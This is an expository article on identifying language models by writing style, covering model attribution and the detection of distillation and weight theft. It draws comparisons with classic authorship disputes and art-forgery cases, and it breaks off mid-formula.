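# Detecting Model Provenance, Distillation and Weight Theft from Output Style

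## What is being claimed when a model is identified by its writing?

Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. They differ enough in vocabulary, punctuation and layout that software can tell many of them apart. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, grew out of disputes over which person wrote a text. Researchers now also apply it to language models to investigate provenance, meaning where a text or a model came from.

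People who ask about provenance want to know different things. A teacher may wonder which chatbot wrote an essay. A developer may suspect that a competitor has copied the developer's model or used its replies to train a new one. Both can have the same kind of evidence, text that resembles a known model's writing, and that resemblance has more than one possible cause.

### Where a model's style comes from

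Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 200,000. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a passage ending "The study found that", where a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with thousands of other tokens sharing most of the rest. Operators can favour the most probable tokens by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from the standard value of 1 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "participants" goes from about 33% more likely than "women" to about 78% more likely.

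The probabilities depend on the passage and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (billions of them in a large model). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Sampling settings leave much less of a trace in the text than the weights do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate texts that one model had produced under different sampling methods. It was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

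The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers shape the weights in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model. Post-training refines it, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and partly by rewarding replies that people prefer. Post-training changes a model's manner considerably. Sun and colleagues' classifier could distinguish the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from its post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) followed two small model families through post-training and scored each family's short stories with a model from the other. Stories from the post-trained versions were 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25% less in the other.

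A single stylistic habit is poor evidence of which model wrote a text. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and Meta's Llama models used none. The base version of one Llama model uses a few (0.49), so Meta's post-training seems to have removed them. But eight published essays by human writers ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so an essay with ten dashes per 1,000 words could come from GPT-4.1 or from a person. Serious tests therefore combine many traits.

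### Three claims that rest on resemblance

Suppose that A is a known model and somebody has noticed that a text, or the output of another model B, reads like A.

The most modest claim is that model A wrote the text, meaning that the text was sampled from probabilities computed with A's weights. The text may instead have come from something that writes like A, such as a different version of A, an unrelated model with similar training, or a person. Comparing it with samples from many candidates narrows down the possible sources, provided that the candidates include models closely related to A. The provider's logs, if they exist, could settle the question.

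A claim of distillation is about how B was trained. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), without copying the teacher's weights. It is common and can require little data. Some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude illicitly, also called the method "widely used and legitimate". If B is A's student, B's training data included A's replies, and training on them changed B's weights so that B behaves more like A.

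A serious rival explanation is that A and B share a common source. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Google's Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Somebody who compared only those two models might conclude that one had been trained on the other's outputs, when neither had. B's developer may also have gathered A's replies from public web pages without ever querying A. An examiner can try to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether B resembles A more closely than it resembles other models with the same public sources. Records of who sent which requests are better evidence, and Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and similar records.

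The third claim is that B contains A's weights, meaning that B's developer started from a copy of A and fine-tuned it, merged it with another model or compressed it. B is then a derived model. Alternatively, B may have its own weights and have picked up A's style through distillation, or both models may descend from an earlier one. The best evidence for the third claim is a match in the weights themselves, but a match in arbitrary details that a student would have little reason to pick up from its teacher's replies is also strong evidence. Even a conclusive match doesn't prove theft, because many developers publish their weights for others to build on. Weight theft means obtaining a copy without permission. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 leak of a model named Miqu as a well-known case. Tests of outputs can't show whether anyone gave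 permission, which has to be established from contracts and access records.

A model can start from one model's weights and be distilled from another. Barolo recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its R1 model and fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on them. Each resulting model contains somewhat altered weights from Meta or Alibaba but is distilled from R1.

When a model is trained on another model's replies, its style seems to point to the teacher. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately on replies from Llama and from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy although they had started from identical weights. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested students with different weights and the same teacher. Its method, ATLAS, attributed two students of GPT to GPT, although one used Qwen's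 weights and the other Llama's. So similarity or difference in style is weak evidence of whether two models share weights.

### What an outsider can see

Most people who use a commercial model don't have access to its weights. They use it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. Specialists call this black-box access. Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually for only the few most likely tokens at each step. This partial view inside the model is called grey-box access. White-box access means having the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. An examiner may have even less than black-box access, with only a finished text and no record of its prompt.

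| What the examiner has | Did A write this text? | Is B a student of A? | Does B contain A's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | Can rank the candidates | Can suggest a teacher, but a common source remains possible | Almost nothing, since style follows training data |
| Chosen prompts and their replies | Can collect fresh samples from each candidate on the same subject | Can compare A and B on identical prompts; a common source remains possible | Can test whether B repeats A's unusual answers |
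| Token probabilities | Can estimate how likely each candidate was to produce these exact words | Finer comparison, same ambiguity | Finer comparison of A's and B's preferences |
| Weights | Can calculate that likelihood directly, if the prompt is known | Little directly, because the student copies no weights | Can compare the two sets of numbers: the strongest evidence |

Token probabilities give more information than ordinary output because they provide several numbers at each step of a reply, not just the chosen word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back and averaged the log probabilities over repeated requests. That was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. This sensitivity helps a customer check whether a service has changed. It is less useful for establishing whether one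 model was derived from another, since a derived model has by definition changed.

Access to these numbers is also shrinking. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tracks access across the leading closed models. OpenAI returned up to 20 probabilities per step for GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, depending on the configuration. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

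Weights are the best evidence of descent, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a large gap in reliability between white-box and black-box methods. But comparing weights requires both sets, and when two companies with closed models are in dispute, neither is likely to have the other's. More often, an owner has full access to its own model but can only send prompts to the suspect model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) designed the test in *Stemma* for roughly that situation. The examiner sees token scores from the source model but only written replies from the suspect model.

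### Fingerprints, watermarks and lists of candidates

The traits described so far are fingerprints, which a model has without anyone planting them. A watermark is a statistical mark that a developer plants in a model or its outputs. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by how an examiner checks them. The examiner checks a fingerprint by measuring whether the suspect is similar enough to a reference, and a watermark by running a detector that looks for the mark with a secret key. Watermarks can't help identify a model that its developer released without one, but when a mark exists, a match is harder to explain as coincidence. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have used both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking" for training a model to give a set reply to a trigger, which is a watermark as defined here because someone plants the reply.

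A fingerprint match also depends on which candidates the examiner considered. In closed-set attribution, the examiner assumes that the true source is on the list and picks the best match. *kNNProxy* (2026) does this for four older models by estimating how probable a text is under each and choosing the most probable, with an average accuracy of 0.84. If the true source is not on the list, the procedure still names a candidate, and the reader cannot tell from the label that it is wrong. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on five models, leaving out xAI's model Grok, and then gave it Grok's writing. It labelled 82.8% of those texts as ChatGPT's.

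Open-set attribution allows that none of the candidates may be the source. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes image-attribution systems that add an explicit "unknown" category. Ko and colleagues do something similar for text, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates. They reject a text if none of the three explains it better than a general-purpose model does. They rejected between 0.6% and 30.2% of texts from students with known teachers, and 68.2% and 74.6% of texts from two models with no reported link to any of the three families. This is much better than never rejecting a text, but it still assigns between a quarter and a third of the unconnected models' texts to one of the three.

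### How much a match is worth

The false positive rate of a test is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues ran their test on 770 pairs of models, counting a pair as related if the underlying models were identical or linked by derivation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 87.8% of the related pairs. Those two figures give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

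87.8% ÷ 1% ≈ 88

A flag is thus about 88 times more probable for a related pair than for an unrelated one. This is strong evidence, but the odds that a flagged model is derived are 88 to 1 only if half the models tested are derived. Suppose an owner screens 100 models, exactly one of which derives from its own. On average the test will flag 0.88 derived models and 0.99 unrelated ones, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be unrelated than derived.

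The figure of 88 also applies only when the alternative explanation is that the two models are unrelated. If a developer replies, "we trained on A's outputs but never had its weights," evaluating that reply requires knowing how often the test flags models trained on A's outputs. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), errors were concentrated in comparisons between models of the same family, so a false positive rate measured on unrelated models can understate the risk of wrongly flagging a model from A's family.

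## What do authorship disputes and art forgeries teach?

Scholars attributed texts and paintings by their style long before language models existed. Some disputes over attribution ended in a confession or a chemical test, so we can check how reliable the stylistic evidence was.

### The *Federalist Papers*

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and Madison later gave different authors for 12 of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle the matter by counting words. Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words in the undisputed essays.

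Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, such as "by", "to" and "upon", which hold sentences together and depend little on the subject. A word like "war" is a poor guide to authorship because its frequency depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, and Madison about once per 6,000.

Each word contributes a likelihood ratio. Mosteller and Wallace illustrated this with "also", supposing that Hamilton used it 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word essay would then contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, the probabilities of finding exactly four are:

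Hamilton: e^(−0.5) × 0.5⁴ ÷ 4! = 0.00158

Madison: e^(−1) × 1⁴ ÷ 4! = 0.0153

Four uses are about ten times more probable if Madison is the author than if Hamilton is. Somebody who started with even odds should now favour Madison by 10 to 1, but somebody who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. If words occur independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so many weak clues can together provide strong evidence.

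The final analysis used 30 words and favoured Madison for all 12 essays. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1, and No. 56, at 800 to 1. The evidence was strong even for the two essays historians had found most doubtful.

Mosteller and Wallace were unusually careful about how far to trust such odds. A writer's rate of using a word varies from essay to essay, but the Poisson distribution assumes it is constant. For one essay by Hamilton, allowing for this variation changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000. In a simpler parallel analysis, they chose their words using half of the essays of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The gap between Hamilton and Madison shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second, and the words they had thought most dependent on topic became almost useless. They also warned of "outrageous events"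 that the calculation left out, such as a blunder in the arithmetic or Madison's heavy revision of Hamilton's drafts. Because of these, they thought that odds of even thousands to one might be too extreme.

### Measuring the distance between styles

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Delta, for ranking a larger number of candidates. The examiner counts common words in each text and converts each frequency to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds or falls short of the average in a comparison collection. Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, write it as:

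Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(T₁) − zᵢ(T₂)|, where zᵢ(T) = (pᵢ(T) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here n is the number of words counted, pᵢ(T) is the frequency of word i in text T, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that word's frequency in the collection. The example below uses invented frequencies per 1,000 words for a disputed text and two candidates.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
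|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (8) | 64, z = 0.5 | 68, z = 1.0 | 56, z = −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| of | 32 (4) | 30, z = −0.5 | 34, z = 0.5 | 28, z = −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| upon | 1 (0.5) | 0.5, z = −1.0 | 1.5, z = 1.0 | 0.25, z = −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Delta is 3.5 ÷ 3 = 1.17 for A and 2.0 ÷ 3 = 0.67 for B, so B is the closer match. Without z-scores, A would be closer, because the raw frequencies differ by a total of 9 for A and 10.25 for B. The word "the" is so common that it outweighs "upon" in those totals. Burrows counted 150 words, and *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that z-scores gave them all equal weight. The calculation is also easy to inspect. Pronin and Kazartsev break each distance down into contributions from single words, and in this example "upon" accounts for more than half of the distance to A.

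Delta also works on text from language models. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) used it to group Russian diary entries, some written by people and some by models. The classic version scored about 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that counted three-word sequences and measured distance differently scored about 0.70, against 0.28 for a neural classifier.

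A difference in style doesn't necessarily mean a different author. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, compared Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* with books by Herman Melville, James Fenimore Cooper and Hawthorne. Software could distinguish it from each author's work, including Hawthorne's, with more than 98% accuracy. But the distinction between the two Hawthorne novels depended on a few words, such as "he", which is more common in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", which is more common in *Gables*. When Koppel and colleagues removed the most distinguishing words in stages, accuracy collapsed for the Hawthorne pair and declined slowly for the others. This procedure, called unmasking, correctly determined whether two books had the same author in more than 90% of cases, but it doesn't work on short texts.

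The same caution applies to models: the two versions of Qwen that Sun and colleagues' classifier separated so easily are parent and descendant.

### Impostors and Robert Galbraith

Ranking candidates by Delta is closed-set attribution, with the weakness that implies. The impostors method instead tests whether one candidate is a better match than a crowd of unrelated writers. *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* introduced it, and Seidman (2013), in *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method*, entered a version in an international competition. For English texts, Seidman's software worked as follows:

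1. Choose 40% of the stylistic features at random, and 100 impostor documents from a pool gathered from the web.
2. Give the candidate a point if the disputed text and the candidate's text are more similar to each other than to any of the impostors.
3. Repeat this 25 times with new random choices.
4. Conclude that the author is the same if the candidate won more than 70% of the rounds.

The software picks features at random because a stranger's writing may resemble the disputed text on a few features by chance, but is unlikely to do so on every selection. Seidman came first in the competition with 75.3% accuracy across English, Greek and Spanish. On the Spanish texts, accuracy fell from 100% in training to 60% in the test, which Seidman attributed to too few training examples.

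Koppel and colleagues used the same idea to attribute 500-word extracts from blogs. When they chose the most similar of 10,000 bloggers, they were right 46% of the time. They then named a blogger only if that blogger was the most similar with at least 90% of the random feature sets, and otherwise answered "Don't Know". With 1,000 candidates, 93.2% of the names they gave were correct, but they named the right blogger for only 39.3% of the extracts.

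The results depend heavily on which impostors are used. Nagy, in *Bootstrap Distance Imposters*, recommends impostors that match the disputed text in genre, topic and register. Otherwise, if the disputed text is a detective story, a candidate may win merely because none of the impostors wrote detective stories. Nagy also warns against reading the share of rounds won as a probability of authorship. One set of English test problems consisted of horror fiction in the style of H. P. Lovecraft, and every entrant in a 2014 competition found it difficult because his style pervaded the texts.

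Stylometry's best-known success combined a comparison of this kind with a tip-off. In 2013 somebody anonymously told the *Sunday Times* that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to a supposed newcomer, Robert Galbraith. The newspaper consulted two scholars, one of whom, Juola, described his work in a blog post, *Rowling and "Galbraith"*. He divided the novel into 11 sections and compared each with a novel by Rowling and novels by Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid.

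Juola measured four features, which gave different results. By the distribution of word lengths, six sections were closest to Rowling and five to James. By the 100 most common words, four were closest to Rowling, four to McDermid, and three to either James or Rendell. By sequences of four characters, eight were closest to McDermid and three to Rowling. By pairs of adjacent words, nine of the eleven were closest to Rowling. Rowling was the only author who came first or second on every feature.

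An author picked at random has a 1 in 2 chance of finishing in the top two of four, and so a 1 in 16 chance of doing so on all four features if the features are independent. Juola admitted to "handwaving" about independence, and the features do overlap, since pairs of words are partly made of common words. Even if 1 in 16 were right, about 62 of every 1,000 unrelated novelists would pass all four tests. The result was valuable because the tip had already singled out Rowling. Genre can't explain the match, since the other three novels were crime fiction and Rowling's was not. Juola said that the analysis proved nothing and someone else could have written like Rowling by accident or design. When the newspaper asked Rowling's agent, Rowling confirmed within a day that she was the author.

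### The "Funeral Elegy"

A poem printed in 1612 under the initials "W. S." mourns William Peter, who was killed that year. The literary scholar Donald Foster tested it against Shakespeare's works and concluded in 1989 that it was possibly, "perhaps even" probably, Shakespeare's. In 1996, after further tests on rare words, he said outright that Shakespeare wrote it. Several North American editions of Shakespeare added the poem, and the claim reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The attribution was wrong, and the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* suggested that the appeal of announcing a new Shakespeare poem had contributed to the mistake.

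For some tests, Foster took the lowest and highest rates at which Shakespeare used a common word in four late plays, adjusted them for the difference between drama and poetry, and checked whether the elegy's rate fell between them. It did for all five words in one set. Craig (2002), in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S.*, repeated the tests with a slightly different collection and different counting rules, such as treating "that's" as "that is". The elegy then failed on "not" and "that", but a sound attribution shouldn't depend on how an examiner counts contractions.

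Foster had also discarded four words that Shakespeare used at steady rates, on the grounds that other writers used them similarly. Craig found that one of them, "by", separated Shakespeare's plays from other people's better than any word Foster kept. MacDonald Jackson had already found that the elegy failed tests based on the discarded words.

There was little to compare the poem with, because Shakespeare left no well-attested elegy and his surviving poems are years older. Craig knew of no connection between Shakespeare and Peter, so apart from two initials there was little evidence from outside the text.

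Foster had considered the likely author, the playwright John Ford, from the start. He had identified Ford as W. S.'s keenest imitator but ruled him out as the author because Ford knew the Peter family and Foster didn't believe that Ford would have deceived them. Elliott and Valenza (2001), in *Smoking Guns and Silver Bullets*, examined the case for Ford. An article by Gilles Monsarrat then persuaded Foster, who wrote in *Times Higher Education* in June 2002 that Monsarrat was probably right, though there wasn't enough evidence to "convict" Ford either. The poem's fit with Shakespeare's habits would have been evidence for Shakespeare only if the poem fitted Ford's habits less well, and Foster had ruled Ford out for reasons unrelated to style.

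### Paintings: style, materials and ownership

A painting is also a physical object, so art historians can study its materials and the record of its owners as well as its style. Evidence from one of these may reveal a mistake about another.

In the 1870s Giovanni Morelli, an Italian critic with medical training, proposed a way of attributing paintings that resembles using function words to attribute texts. He reasoned that copyists concentrate on conspicuous features such as composition and facial expression, so earlobes, fingernails and hands are better evidence because painters tend to repeat them out of habit. Morelli attributed to Giorgione a reclining Venus that the Dresden gallery had catalogued as a copy after Titian, and most scholars still credit Giorgione with much of it. But he also published drawings of painters' typical ears and hands, which forgers could study as easily as curators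 could.

Computers can measure details that are harder to imitate deliberately. In *A Digital Technique for Art Authentication* (2004), Siwei Lyu, Daniel Rockmore and Hany Farid analysed 13 landscape drawings once attributed to Pieter Bruegel the Elder. Experts now consider eight genuine and five imitations. The researchers cut each scan into 64 squares and applied a wavelet transform, which separates an image into components by scale and direction, from broad shapes to fine lines. They summarised each square with 72 statistics and used these to calculate how much the drawings differed from one another. The genuine drawings clustered together and the imitations lay further out. This matches the experts' opinions, but the researchers also used those opinions to judge the method, and 13 drawings are too few for a useful error rate.

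In 2008, teams from Princeton, Penn State and Maastricht reported promising results from studying Vincent van Gogh's brushwork in scans of 101 paintings, most of them his, from two Dutch museums. *Detection of Forgery in Paintings Using Supervised Learning* (2009), by Güngör Polatkan and colleagues, re-examined some of the successful experiments and found that the sharpness of the images was correlated with authenticity, so the software could have been responding to the scans instead of the brushwork. Polatkan's team scanned a new set of originals and copies, all under the same conditions. Several methods that had worked before now failed, although one approach still showed promise.

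A later study, *Rhythmic Brushstrokes Distinguish van Gogh from His Contemporaries* (2012), extracted individual brushstrokes automatically. Jia Li and colleagues found that the traits separating van Gogh from other painters differed from those separating his own periods, so an examiner needs different features to attribute a painting than to date it.

The dispute over Jackson Pollock was about whether a test had any value. Richard Taylor, Adam Micolich and David Jonas argued in 1999 that Pollock's drip paintings are fractal, meaning that similar patterns recur at different scales. To measure this, they covered an image with a grid of squares of side L and counted the number N that contained paint. In a fractal, N is proportional to L^(−D), where D is about 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a filled surface. They reported that D rose from close to 1 to about 1.7 over Pollock's career.

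The test became important in practice when Alex Matter, whose parents had been friends of Pollock, announced that he had found more than 20 possible Pollocks. Taylor analysed six and found that they didn't match Pollock's patterns. In 2006 Katherine Jones-Smith and Harsh Mathur replied that the range of scales was too narrow to show that any of the paintings were fractal, and that a crude drawing of stars met the published criteria. Taylor and colleagues disputed this. In *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis* (2009), Jones-Smith, Mathur and Lawrence Krauss concluded from paintings by Pollock and others that the criteria provide no information about authenticity.

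Conservators at Harvard found pigments in some of Matter's paintings that weren't available until after Pollock's death in 1956. This is strong evidence that Pollock didn't paint them, but it does little to show that the fractal test works, because a test that rejected every painting would also have rejected these.

Han van Meegeren deceived experts by giving them what they hoped to find. Some scholars suspected that Johannes Vermeer had painted religious scenes that were now lost. In the 1930s van Meegeren painted such a scene, *The Supper at Emmaus*, on a seventeenth-century canvas. Oil paint takes decades to harden, and until then alcohol can soften it, so he mixed the pigments with a synthetic resin and baked the canvas. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority, pronounced it Vermeer's masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum acquired it. Van Meegeren's later forgeries looked less like Vermeer's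 accepted works, but experts could now compare them with *Emmaus*, which they thought was genuine.

The fraud came to light because investigators traced a painting's ownership. After the Second World War, they followed a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's collection back to van Meegeren and arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to forging it and painted another forgery under supervision. Chemists found the resin, which didn't exist in Vermeer's day. Some people still believed *Emmaus* was a Vermeer, and in the 1960s Bernard Keisch tested the lead in its white paint. Refining lead ore removes most of the radium that replenishes lead-210, a radioactive form of lead. The surplus lead-210 then halves about every 22 years, so almost none would remain after three centuries. *Emmaus* still had about ten times more lead-210 than its radium could account for.

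Ownership records can be forged as well. In the 1980s and 1990s John Drewe planted false documents in British archives, including the Tate's, to invent ownership histories for paintings forged by John Myatt. Myatt had used modern household paint, so examining the materials could have exposed the forgeries.

### When the author is a model

The first lesson for language models is the need for a suitable comparison population. If somebody suspects that model B derives from model A, that population should include the models most likely to be confused with A, as Ford was with Shakespeare. The samples also have to be genuine. Text posted online as A's may come from another model, and, like *Emmaus*, it would then distort later comparisons.

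Controlling for genre is much easier with models than with human authors. Scholars can't ask Shakespeare for an elegy to compare with the one from 1612, but an examiner can send A and B the same prompts and collect thousands of replies. This reduces the problem of topic and removes most of the uncertainty caused by small samples. It doesn't make up for a badly chosen comparison population, and irrelevant differences can still mislead a classifier, as the unequally sharp scans did. If A's service adds hidden formatting instructions and B's doesn't, the classifier may be detecting those instructions.

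Forgers who know the test are a greater threat. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, notes that forgers complicate attribution by trying to mislead, but reports optimism that unconscious habits in their use of common words would still give them away. Asking a model to imitate someone may not be enough to hide such habits. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, GPT-4o's imitations of particular people failed to get past established tests. A developer can more effectively evade a published test by running it on its own model and retraining until the result changes. Training can alter the frequency of "upon" as readily as that of any other word, so there is no reason to assume that some of a model's habits are beyond its developer's control.

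Model theft also differs from art forgery in that a copy of a model's weights is exact. A copyist's hand differs from the original painter's, and most of the art cases depended on finding that difference. With the same software and settings, a copied model assigns the same probability to every token as the original, so no amount of text can reveal whether the owner or a thief is running it. But separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree so precisely, whereas two people can easily share a habit.

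The closest equivalent to pigment analysis is comparing the models' weights, and the closest equivalent to ownership records is the logs of who downloaded a model or sent it requests. An outsider who has only style to go on faces a further difficulty, because a provider can replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas Hamilton's published essays will not change. An examiner who hasn't saved dated samples may compare a suspect with a version of A that didn't exist when the suspect was trained.

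## Can a text show which model wrote it?

Software can usually identify which model wrote an unedited text of a few hundred words if it has been trained on samples from every candidate model. Accuracy is much lower when the true source is not among the candidates, when it is a newer version of one of them, or when someone has rewritten the text. Most published accuracies above 95% come from tests without these difficulties.

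### Why models write differently

A classifier can often tell which model wrote a text, even though developers train their models on heavily overlapping collections of web pages, encyclopedias and forums. Sun and colleagues compared four open models of similar size, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Even with the base versions, a classifier identified the source of 87.3% of texts, compared with 25% for guessing. Differences in pre-training data are a likely reason, but much smaller differences can be enough. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that could distinguish models differing only in details such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data.

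Post-training then makes models easier to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 96.3% accuracy on the post-trained versions of the same four models. For Llama and Qwen, the hardest pair to separate, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 97.8%. Each developer fine-tunes on its own example replies and has its own idea of a good answer. If the people scoring replies prefer bold headings, the model may learn to use them even where they aren't needed.

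The effect of post-training is clearest in layout. Sun and colleagues replaced the words of each text with "xxx" and kept only the markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. A classifier could still identify the source of 77.7% of the post-trained models' replies, but only 38.5% of the base models' texts, probably because base models tend to write plain text.

### Which features give the source away

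In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 replies per model. It correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of the remaining replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then altered the texts to find out what the classifier was relying on. Removing punctuation and formatting reduced accuracy only to 95.1%. Shuffling the remaining words reduced it to 88.9%, so most of the signal lies in which words a model uses and how often. Shuffling the letters as well reduced it to 39.1%.

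A much simpler classifier, which counted single words and pairs of words, reached 85.5%. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the others did. Mosteller and Wallace counted function words like these in the *Federalist Papers*. Openings are especially revealing. Given only the first token of a reply, the neural classifier was right about half the time. These habits come from 2024 models, and an examiner shouldn't expect to find them in later ones.

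Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the replies. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. They concluded that the models' replies differ in meaning as well as wording. That is plausible, because a paraphrase keeps the original model's points and examples. But they trained their classifiers on texts that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in the same way. An examiner who doesn't know that a text is a paraphrase won't have matching samples to train on, and will probably do worse.

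### From rival families to near-copies

Modarres and colleagues studied how far this kind of identification can go, both as the candidates become more alike and as the clues disappear. They began with one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected replies to 799 prompts. They measured four groups of features:

- **Layout:** length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition.
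- **Grammar:** range of vocabulary, function words and sequences of parts of speech.
- **Wording:** words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters.
- **Meaning:** an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's content.

The table gives the percentage of replies that a simple statistical classifier attributed correctly after each change to the text. Guessing would score 12.5%.

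| Text | Layout | Grammar | Wording | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| A: words cut from both ends | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| B: A, with formatting removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| C: B, with capitals, punctuation and emojis removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9 | 58.2 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
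| Everything paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| A third paraphrased, then all the cuts in C | 24.5 | 46.5 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Everything paraphrased, then all the cuts in C | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

The 81.4% for original replies is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but this doesn't show that newer models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues used eight candidates instead of five, a simpler classifier, and about 640 training replies per model instead of 10,000.

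Removing the visible clues reduces accuracy far less for wording than for layout. Even after full paraphrasing and all the removals, the combined features identify the source more than four times as often as guessing would. Removing formatting, capitals and punctuation hardly changes what a text means, yet it lowers accuracy in the "meaning" column from 60.8% to 50.9%. The embedding used for that column must therefore capture some style as well as meaning, as Modarres and colleagues acknowledge.

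They next compared pairs of related models, for which guessing would be right half the time. With all four groups of features, accuracy within families ranged from 61.4% for two sizes of Llama 3.1 to 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small. It was 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. For the six Llama pairs, full paraphrasing and all the cuts left accuracy between 54.7% and 59.9%, so a single reply is then almost useless for deciding between them.

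Students were easier to tell apart from their teachers than one might expect, with an accuracy of 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. This is compatible with Ko and colleagues' finding that software could match students to their teachers, because a student can resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other candidate and still have habits of its own. But if the student is not among the candidates, its texts may well be wrongly attributed to the teacher.

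The closest comparison used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small update to add to them. Modarres and colleagues trained updates for a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics problems and then varied the strength of each update:

W(α) = W₀ + α × ΔW

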